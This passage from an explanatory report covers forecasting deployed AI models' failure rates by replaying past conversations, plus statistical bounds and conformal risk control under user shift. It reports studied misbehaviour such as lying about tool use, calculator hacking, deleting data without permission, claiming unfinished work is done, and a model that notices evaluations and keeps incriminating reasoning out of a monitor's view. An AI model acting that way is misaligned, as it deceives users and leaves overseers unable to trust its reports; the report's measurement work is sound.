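which is lowest, on average, when the forecast is correct. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation about two-thirds of the time.

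Twenty categories from one release are too few to settle whether simulation adds anything. The scoring rule penalizes an error by a given factor more when the failure is common, so a few categories decide the result. Simulation would have had the better average without fabricated facts, but its average would have been much worse without lying about tools, where it did best. There are also doubts about how well OpenAI's grader measures fabricated facts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, describes that grader as less precise, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds that removing personal details from conversations may cause false positives.

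Simulation was also more accurate than rate estimates based on the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047. The prompt-based estimates were crude because, for each category, the researchers fitted a line through the results of just three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 11.4.

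### Changes to the registered forecasts

Williams and colleagues first registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

They then found two mistakes. They had calculated the Challenging Prompts estimates incorrectly, and someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured simulation. The p-values changed as follows:

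| Stage | Simulation against unchanged rates | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either alternative. The researchers say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for publishing all three stages and for making corrections that went against their own method.

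OpenAI's blog post is less complete. It calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" without mentioning that the team revised them after release, and it leaves out the failed test against the assumption that rates would not change. It compares simulation with that assumption only for the 11 categories of failure whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation was closer to the actual rate in eight of them, but these are by definition the categories where assuming no change was badly wrong. Simulation was closer in only three of the other nine.

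Other accounts also omit the failed test. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the 92% and 54% figures without mentioning it. A forum summary of the work by Williams and colleagues attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study, although that figure combines three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the score was four out of four, compared with two out of four.

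### Looking for new kinds of failure

Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new form of misbehaviour in this traffic, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. They later ran their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and found that it would have revealed the problem before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

The researchers had also registered the hypothesis that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of answers, and an audit of real conversations found none. At that rate, a behaviour would occur about 20 times in 700,000 answers, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The conclusion therefore depends on the audit detecting any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times, which the researchers assumed but did not test.

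According to the blog post, the method can detect failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. A simulation with 200,000 conversations would still have a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs at exactly that rate. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, but have not yet tried this.

### Errors from the conversations and errors from the environment

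A forecast can be wrong because users have started to have different conversations, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the live product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write r(5.4→5.2) for GPT-5.4's failure rate when it continues conversations from GPT-5.2's time in use, r(5.4→5.4) for its rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) for its actual rate. Then

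r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the total forecast error, expressed as a ratio. Only the conversations differ in the first bracket, and only the environment differs in the second. The two errors can partly cancel. For example, newer conversations might make a failure twice as common while the simulation overstates its rate by half.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking forecast. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

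The result suggests that a developer replaying a random sample of its own recent traffic should first make sure the replay works properly. Using such a sample already removes most of the population mismatch, so the result does not show that mismatch matters little in practice. Both sets of conversations came from ChatGPT's consumer users, a few months apart, with no great change in what the product could do. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would remain accurate after a sudden change in a model's abilities.

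Even so, a factor of 2.5 is substantial. The test of the invented assistant understated the failure rate by a factor of only 2.1, even though its proportions of groups A, B and C were badly wrong. The factor of 2.5 doesn't measure only changes in the users, because the newer prefixes also contain GPT-5.4's own earlier answers.

The decomposition provides no information about excluded users, because they are missing from both sides of every comparison. Suppose the logs of the invented assistant again omit group C, and a new model fails as often as the old one in every group. The simulation forecasts a failure rate of 1.93%, and the check after release also finds 1.93%, but the true rate is 3.45%. The check can't detect this coverage bias because it is the same before and after release. ChatGPT's failure rates for business customers or people who upload files could be much higher or lower than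 the published ones, and the forecasts would have looked just as good.

Grading errors can stay hidden in the same way. If the grader misses half of all failures in both the simulation and the live product, the forecast and the measured rate will match, but both will be half the true failure rate.

### How recent the conversations should be

Williams and colleagues drew their prefixes from a long period to cover more kinds of use and to smooth out seasonal changes. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December to 31 January, so even the newest were almost six weeks older than the first GPT-5.4 conversations used to check the forecasts.

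The researchers now think that more recent data might have been better, because a typical failure rate varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next. If this variation comes from the mix of conversations rather than from updates to the system's instructions, the most recent weeks should be the best guide to the weeks after release. They did not report forecasts based only on recent weeks, so the advice is plausible but untested. However, the failure rates that varied most did so more between models than during one model's time in use.

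### Replaying conversations that involve tools

A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task. To replay the task, the developer needs the files and services as they were when it first ran. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The imitating model could use

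- the original conversation, including what the tools had returned,
- a copy of the code from that time, in which it could run commands,
- a database of past tool calls and their results, and
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model the real and the simulated continuation of a task and asked which was real. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of these four resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones, which is more direct evidence that the forecasts could work.

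The original conversation is a good guide when the new model makes the same tool calls as the old one, but a less reliable guide when the new model does something different. This weakness matters because the simulation is meant to find new behaviour. The test also covered only employees' tasks for which OpenAI had the complete code.

In later tests, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one less often. OpenAI reports that this happened 42% of the time in simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Both tests used a newer model as the judge, which may be better at noticing differences.

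### OpenAI's later forecasts

In April 2026, before the paper came out, OpenAI called the method experimental and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. The forecasts for GPT-5.5 were for the model without the product's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected the actual rates to be lower.

By July the replay had improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only how well the simulation reproduces the product. A forecast for a new model can also be wrong because users change what they ask. The simulation excluded conversations with images or other media.

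OpenAI never properly checked the GPT-5.5 forecasts, because it had changed its simulation so much that the forecasts and the actual rates were no longer comparable. It said it would prioritize such checks in future reports. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the old grading procedure and running it again after release, even if a better one is available.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared simulated rates for the old and new models so that errors affecting both equally would cancel out. The simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI treated a change as significant if its p-value was below 0.1, without correcting for the number of categories. At that threshold, about two of every 20 categories with no real change would appear significant by chance.

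One later forecast agreed with what happened. Simulations of employees' coding tasks suggested that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI monitored its employees' real use and found increases of similar size. However, some of the simulated tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based entirely on old conversations.

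In the same kind of test in September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks and found 34 serious incidents with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but in 9.6% of tasks GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation. The figure was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Among tasks where neither model mentioned this, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious incidents.

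That comparison can't exclude cases in which a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write that down. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning to identify misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI describes the results as a signal about use inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for outside users.

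### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators can't read ChatGPT's logs, but anyone can use the WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final answers for 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

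The comparison suggests that old data from a different group of users can still give a rough idea of common failures. The comparison can't show how much of the extra error comes from the data's age, because WildChat's users also differ from ChatGPT's. They used a free service on another website and knew that their conversations would be public. About two-thirds of the conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

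WildChat contains few tasks in which a model uses tools or works through many steps. In their WildChat study, Sheahan and Carroll identified six kinds of failure closely connected to such tasks, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. They report forecast errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the others. That ratio can't describe a typical case, because 95% of all their forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate, so a few extreme misses probably account for most of it. Forecast errors for these failures were also significantly larger on a separate measure that allows for the small number of cases, so the forecasts do seem worse for these failures, though how much worse is uncertain.

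Companies also rarely show outsiders a model's full reasoning, which graders can use to recognise deception. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 in the paper, and from 3.6 to 4.0 in Sheahan and Carroll's analysis. The figures differ because Sheahan and Carroll included two more models. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

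Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for finding misaligned behaviour, and their rankings on the two tests had a correlation of 0.97. This shows that the tests agree about which models misbehave more, but it doesn't show that either test gives the right failure rates. The grader was an OpenAI model, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may favour OpenAI's models.

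No other laboratory appears to have publicly compared such forecasts with its own failure rates after release, although Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to test how well public data predicts theirs. Outside commentators have mostly discussed the method's aim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, welcomed OpenAI's shift from difficult prompts to actual traffic in *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's system card. Independent researchers can replay WildChat with any model they can access, but they cannot check the resulting forecasts without failure rates from real use, which only the companies can measure.

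## Stating a risk bound when the user population shifts

A developer who cannot measure the failure rate in use can sometimes set an upper bound on it. How low that bound is depends on what the developer knows about how users differ from the test sample.

### Ceilings from partial knowledge

The rate in use differs from the rate in the test by Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) · h(x). Since h(x) is a probability, the sum can't exceed the total of its positive differences P(x) − Q(x), which is the total variation distance. Therefore

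R_P ≤ R_Q + TV

For the invented assistant, this gives 1.65% plus 40 points, or 41.65%. The bound is correct but useless, because it covers the case where 40% of use consists of inputs that never came up in the test and always make the assistant fail.

A limit on the weights rules that out. If no input is more than five times as common in use as in the test, every weight is at most 5, so R_P is at most 5 × 1.65%, or 8.25%. R_P would reach 8.25% only if every failure in the test had the maximum weight.

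A reader who knows only the effective sample size can calculate a ceiling too. The chi-square divergence is roughly n/n_eff − 1, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

R_P ≤ R_Q + √(χ² · R_Q(1 − R_Q))

With 10,000 conversations and an effective sample size of 4,412, the ceiling is 16.0%.

| What the developer knows | Ceiling on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| The total variation distance is 0.40 | 41.65% |
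| The effective sample size is 4,412 out of 10,000 | 16.0% |
| No weight exceeds 5 | 8.25% |
| Each group's failure rate, but not its share of use | 8% |
| Each group's failure rate and its share of use | 3.45% |

The fourth row is the failure rate of group C, the worst group, since no mixture of the three groups can fail more often than that. These figures ignore sampling error. Accounting for it raises the last three to about 9.5%, 10.4% and 4.1%.

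Every row assumes covariate shift. The first three rows also need distances and weights for individual inputs, which figures for whole groups can understate. In the earlier example where the test had too few beginners in group C, those beginners made up 1% of the test and 12.5% of use, so their weight was 12.5, not 5, and the corresponding ceiling is 20.6%.

### A group that nobody tested

Suppose a new group makes up 10% of use, the test contains nobody from it, and the tested groups have an average failure rate of 3.45% in use. The overall failure rate is then between 3.1% (0.9 × 3.45%), if the assistant never fails the new group, and 13.1%, if it always does.

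No weighting can narrow this range, because the test results would be identical in both cases. Testing the other groups more heavily does not help either, because the width of the range equals the untested share. A small random sample from the missing group can narrow it. If 60 random conversations from that group contain no failures, its failure rate is below 4.9% with 95% confidence, and the upper end of the range falls from 13.1% to about 3.6%.

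A system that can decline requests could simply decline the untested group, and Liu and colleagues work out in *Certify or Refuse* when that is enough. Suppose the system must answer at least a share β of all conversations and fail in at most a share α of those it answers. Nobody can certify both if the untested share is larger than

1 − (1 − α)β

With α at 5% and β at 95%, the cutoff is 9.75%. A developer with 10% of use untested is just over it, even if the system never fails the tested groups. To answer 95% of all conversations, the system would have to answer untested ones that make up at least 5% of the total. If all of those failed, 5/95, or 5.3%, of its answers would be failures.

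### Differences that nobody measured

Conversations from a tested group can still fail more often in use than in the test, as they did for the beginners in group C. Lou and Luo (2026) warn in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* that such a difference can break a guarantee even when every statistic calculated from unscored data looks normal.

Sensitivity analysis estimates how large the unmeasured difference would have to be to overturn a claim. The developer assumes that within each group, the odds of failure in use are at most Γ times the odds in the test, and recalculates the overall failure rate for several values of Γ.

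| Γ | Highest failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45% |
| 1.5 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 6.5% |
| 3 | 9.3% |

A claim that the assistant fails in fewer than 5% of conversations therefore holds only if the unmeasured difference raises the odds by less than 50%, before allowing for sampling error.

Known differences help to judge which values of Γ are plausible. Accounting for the missing beginners raised group C's failure rate from 8% to 12.5%, which corresponds to a Γ of about 1.6. Ignoring the groups would have given 1.65% instead of 3.45%, a difference of a factor of 2.1 in the odds. If the developer suspects that an unmeasured trait is as important as group membership, the ceiling should be about 6.9%. This comparison is only a guide, because unmeasured traits may matter more than measured ones.

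### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

Instead of only measuring the failure rate, a developer can make the assistant more cautious until the rate is acceptable. Suppose a filter gives each conversation a risk score between 0 and 1, and the assistant passes conversations above some threshold to a person. Conformal risk control chooses the threshold from scored examples, called calibration data:

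1. Define the loss as 1 if the assistant answers and fails, and 0 otherwise.
2. Choose a limit for the expected loss, such as 5%.
3. For each threshold, count the failures among the calibration conversations that the assistant would answer.
4. Add one to that count and divide by n + 1, where n is the number of calibration conversations.
5. Use the most permissive threshold for which the result is within the limit.

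Here is an invented case with 99 calibration conversations:

| Highest score that the assistant answers | Conversations answered | Failures | (Failures + 1) / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 90 | 6 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 62 | 2 | 3% |

The developer sets the threshold at 0.6. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) states the guarantee as an expected loss of at most 5% on the next conversation.

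The proof of the 5% limit relies on exchangeability. The ideal threshold is the most permissive one at which the assistant would answer and fail in at most five of 100 conversations, made up of the 99 already scored and the next one. If the conversations are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the 100, so it has at most a 5% chance of being one of the failures. The developer can't find this threshold because nobody has scored the next conversation yet, so the rule counts it as a failure in advance, which is why step 4 adds one. The threshold the rule chooses is never more permissive than the ideal one, and a stricter threshold never adds failures, so the 5% limit holds. If use has shifted towards group C, the next conversation is no longer equally likely to be any of the 100, and the proof no longer applies.

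The proof also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. A developer who counts needless handovers as failures violates this condition. An unsafe threshold can then pass by luck, which becomes more likely as the developer tries more thresholds. For 100 thresholds, Aldirawi and colleagues' theorem shows that the risk exceeds the target by at most 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration examples and 1.8 points with 10,000. This assumes that the examples are independent and that the strictest threshold is safe on average. The developer can make up for the excess by setting a lower target.

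Readers can easily miss that the limit counts wrong answers as a share of all problems, including those for which the model submits nothing. Chen and Li (*Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, 2026) used the method to decide which of a language model's answers to maths problems to submit. They withheld an answer if the model assigned too low a probability to its least expected words and symbols. With a limit of 6.5%, the model submitted wrong answers to 7.1% of the problems in one test set and 5.8% in another. The 7.1% doesn't contradict the guarantee, which holds on average over possible calibration and test data. The model submitted answers to only 41% of the problems in the first set, so about 17% of its submitted answers were wrong. On the second, harder set, about 26% were.

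### Weighting the calibration data

Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to correct for covariate shift in conformal prediction, a related method that outputs a set of possible answers meant to include the right one. According to Lou and Luo, the developers of conformal risk control adapted the correction to their method for cases in which the weights are known. Each calibration conversation counts in proportion to its importance weight, and so does the next conversation:

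(Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ + w_next) / (Σ wᵢ + w_next) ≤ limit

Suppose the 99 conversations include 79 from group A, 15 from group B and 5 from group C, with the usual weights of 0.5, 2.33 and 5. The weights add up to 99.5. The left side of the inequality now depends on the group of the next conversation:

| Highest score answered | Failures | Next from A | Next from B | Next from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 in A, 1 in B, 1 in C | 8.8% | 10.5% | 12.8% |
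| 0.4 | 2 in A | 1.5% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.2 | None | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% |

The 0.6 threshold passed without weights but fails for every group with them. The assistant can answer conversations with scores up to 0.4 from groups A and B, but only up to 0.2 from group C. The 5% limit still applies to the average over all users, not to each group separately.

The formula includes the next conversation's weight, so the assistant declines inputs that the calibration data barely cover. The medical records in an earlier example had a weight of 2,000. Even with 10,000 calibration conversations, the next record alone would bring the left side to about 18%, so the assistant would pass every such conversation to a person.

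Leaving out the next input's weight matters most in small samples. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example with ten equally weighted calibration scores and a 90% target. Without the next input's weight, the prediction set contains the right answer only 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time.

### What changes when the weights are estimated

A developer rarely knows the weights exactly. Lou and Luo derived a bound for a loss between 0 and 1 when the developer has estimated the weights from separate data. With high probability,

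rate in use ≤ limit + Δ_w · Δ_s + Δ_shift + sampling error

Δ_w is the average absolute error in the weights. Δ_s is half the largest difference in expected loss between any two inputs. Δ_shift covers unmeasured differences between test and use, which sensitivity analysis also addresses.

Weight errors do little harm if all inputs are about equally risky, because the weight error is multiplied by the variation in risk. The out-of-date weights, which assumed shares of 45%, 35% and 20% for the three groups, have an average error of 0.05 + 0 + 0.05, or 0.10. If the assistant answers everything and inputs differ only by group, Δ_s is half the difference between 8% and 1%, or 3.5 points. The product is 0.35 points, which is exactly the difference between the true rate of 3.45% and the 3.10% that those weights give. But the developer can't calculate Δ_w without knowing the true weights, or Δ_shift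 without scoring real conversations.

Lou and Luo also designed a stricter rule to keep the error rate below 10% for at least 95% of calibration sets, rather than only on average. They tested it on images of clothing, with more hard images in use than in calibration. They estimated the weights with a classifier that used the image model's predicted probabilities and several measures of its confidence. The error rate exceeded 10% in 6.5% of trials, close to the intended 5%. When the classifier used only the probabilities, the error rate exceeded 10% in 28.0% of trials. The effective sample size stayed at about 80% of the actual one, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

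In this experiment, the ordinary weighted rule kept the average error rate at 9.9%, but the error rate exceeded 10% in 45% of trials. An average guarantee covers only the mean across calibration sets, while a developer deploys one threshold chosen from one set. Lou and Luo also found a case of the Big Data Paradox in a simulation, where a rule that ignored the shift exceeded its limit in 28% of trials with 10 calibration examples and in every trial with 250.

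Pournaderi shows that a threshold can vary less with estimated weights than with the true ones if the developer fits a simple model of the weights partly on the calibration inputs. To measure this variation by resampling, the developer has to re-estimate the weights in every resample, because the usual shortcut of keeping them fixed gives the wrong answer. Pournaderi also proves that the threshold's precision improves at the usual rate, with the square root of the sample size, only if the chi-square divergence is finite.

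### A separate threshold for each group

A developer who meets the limit in every group does not need to estimate the mix of users. If the assistant fails in at most 5% of its answers to each group, it fails in at most 5% overall, however large or small each group is. This works only for groups the developer has tested, and only if their failure rates stay the same.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a single threshold. Three small language models answered school science questions and declined when their confidence was low. The error limit was 10% of answered questions. The calibration data contained equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of the test questions were hard and only 17% were easy. The researchers repeated the experiment 500 times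 with different random splits of the questions.

| Model | Trials over the limit, one threshold | Trials over the limit, a threshold for each difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39% | 7% |

The method is supposed to exceed the limit in at most 5% of trials, so separate thresholds met the target for two models and narrowly missed it for the third. The single threshold exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials even without a shift, so the shift does not explain all of its failures. In these results, the confidence of a model other than the one answering determined which questions counted as hard. When Salem and colleagues used the answering model's own confidence instead, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 15% to 47% of trials.

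They report how many more questions go unanswered under a stricter method, tested without a shift. The method sets thresholds at several levels, from all questions down to questions of a single difficulty, and adjusts for the number of groups so that the limit holds in all of them at once. The share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen, from 70% to 48% for Llama, and from 29% to 8% for Gemma. The adjustment accounts for about 11 of the 37 percentage points Qwen lost.

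Much of the stricter method's safety comes from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues also tuned a single threshold so that the model answered the same number of questions as under the stricter method. This threshold protected the worst-off difficulty group about equally well in five of six comparisons. However, a developer wouldn't know in advance how many questions the model should decline, and group thresholds find a safe level automatically.

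Small groups limit how finely a developer can divide the data. Each group needs its own 29 error-free trials to certify an error rate below 10% with a 5% chance of wrongly certifying it, or 44 if that 5% is split across five groups.

### When no method can certify the limit

A system can meet any limit on wrong answers by declining almost everything, so a promise to meet such a limit is useful only with a second promise about how much the system will answer. Liu and colleagues considered a developer who has test examples with scores and traffic without them, and who knows only an upper limit on the weights. They proved that no method can reliably certify both promises in every case where both are true, however much data the developer collects.

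Their proof uses inputs that come in many small pairs. Suppose the system fails on 70% of one kind of input in each pair and 30% of the other, and the test contains both equally often. In use, one kind is three times as common as the other. The failure rate in use is then 60% if the riskier kind is the common one, and 40% if the safer kind is. Test scores show which kind is riskier and traffic shows which is more common, but the developer can connect the two only with a scored example and a traffic example from the same pair. For any amount of data, there can be so many pairs that this almost never happens, and the two cases then look the same. If the limit is 50%, a method that rarely certifies the system when its failure rate is 60% must therefore often refuse to certify it when the rate is 40%.

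The proof concerns one artificial setting, in which the system must answer half of the questions and may get half of those wrong. It shows that no method works in every setting, but not that certification usually fails. The 8.25% ceiling in the first table is still valid because it does not depend on telling the two cases apart. It is based on a worst-case assumption, and would be too high to be useful if failures were common.

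Knowing the exact weights solves the problem. Dividing the inputs into a fixed number of cells also solves it, if the cells are chosen before looking at the data and every input within a cell has the same weight. Liu and colleagues built a practical method on that second assumption. It estimates each cell's weight, adds a margin for the error in those estimates, and certifies the system only if both promises pass their tests. Otherwise, it withholds certification and reports which test failed.

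The method issued no false certificates in 1,024 simulated settings, but it certified the system in only eight of them. A version that knew the true weights certified it in 583. In one setting, the method needed about a million examples to certify the system every time, 64 times as many as the version with known weights, though the two also differed in other ways. Using more cells makes it more plausible that the weights are constant within each cell, but it also makes certification harder. With about a million examples, the method always certified the system with four cells, did so 72% of the time with eight, and never did with 16. If the weights vary within a cell, the method can issue false certificates without any warning.

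Liu and colleagues also tried the method on two language models, with calibration questions about encyclopedia articles and target questions about news stories. To be approved, a model had to answer 60% of the news questions and get no more than 10% of those answers wrong. The method refused approval in all 2,000 trials. Later scoring supported the refusals, since the better model could answer only about 21% of the questions within the error limit, and the other about 5%. A simpler method that treated the estimated weights as exact approved the weaker model in 99.9% of trials, although about 28% of its answers were wrong.

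### What a published bound should state

A reader can use a bound only if the developer says where it applies. For the invented assistant, the details might be as follows:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Conversations on the consumer app, each counted once |
| Dates | Test and traffic sample both from October 2026 |
| Exclusions | Business accounts and deleted conversations |
| Weights | 0.5, 2.33 and 5, from each group's share of logged use; groups fixed before testing; no clipping |
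| Effective sample size | 4,412 by Kish's formula, 2,829 for this kind of failure |
| Untested share | 2% of the population: conversations with attached files |
| Changes that would void the bound | A new model or new system instructions; group C above 34% of use |

Unlike exclusions, the untested share is covered by the claim, so it has to count towards the bound. The upper end of the interval for the tested conversations is 4.1%, and the developer might publish a limit of 5% to leave room for some change in use. If the 2% of conversations with attachments all failed, the rate for the whole population could then reach 0.98 × 5% + 2%, or 6.9%.

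The 34% comes from the groups' failure rates. If group C's share of use grows to slightly more than 34% and group A's shrinks by the same amount, the upper end of the interval reaches 5%. The developer can watch for this shift in the logs without scoring any conversations. The limit would also fail if the odds of failure within the groups rose by more than about a fifth, which the developer could detect only by scoring new conversations.

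Changes to the product can void a bound even if the users stay the same. When Salem and colleagues changed the prompt so that Qwen reasoned before answering, its error rate under the old threshold rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibrating on answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered 36% of the questions instead of 67%.
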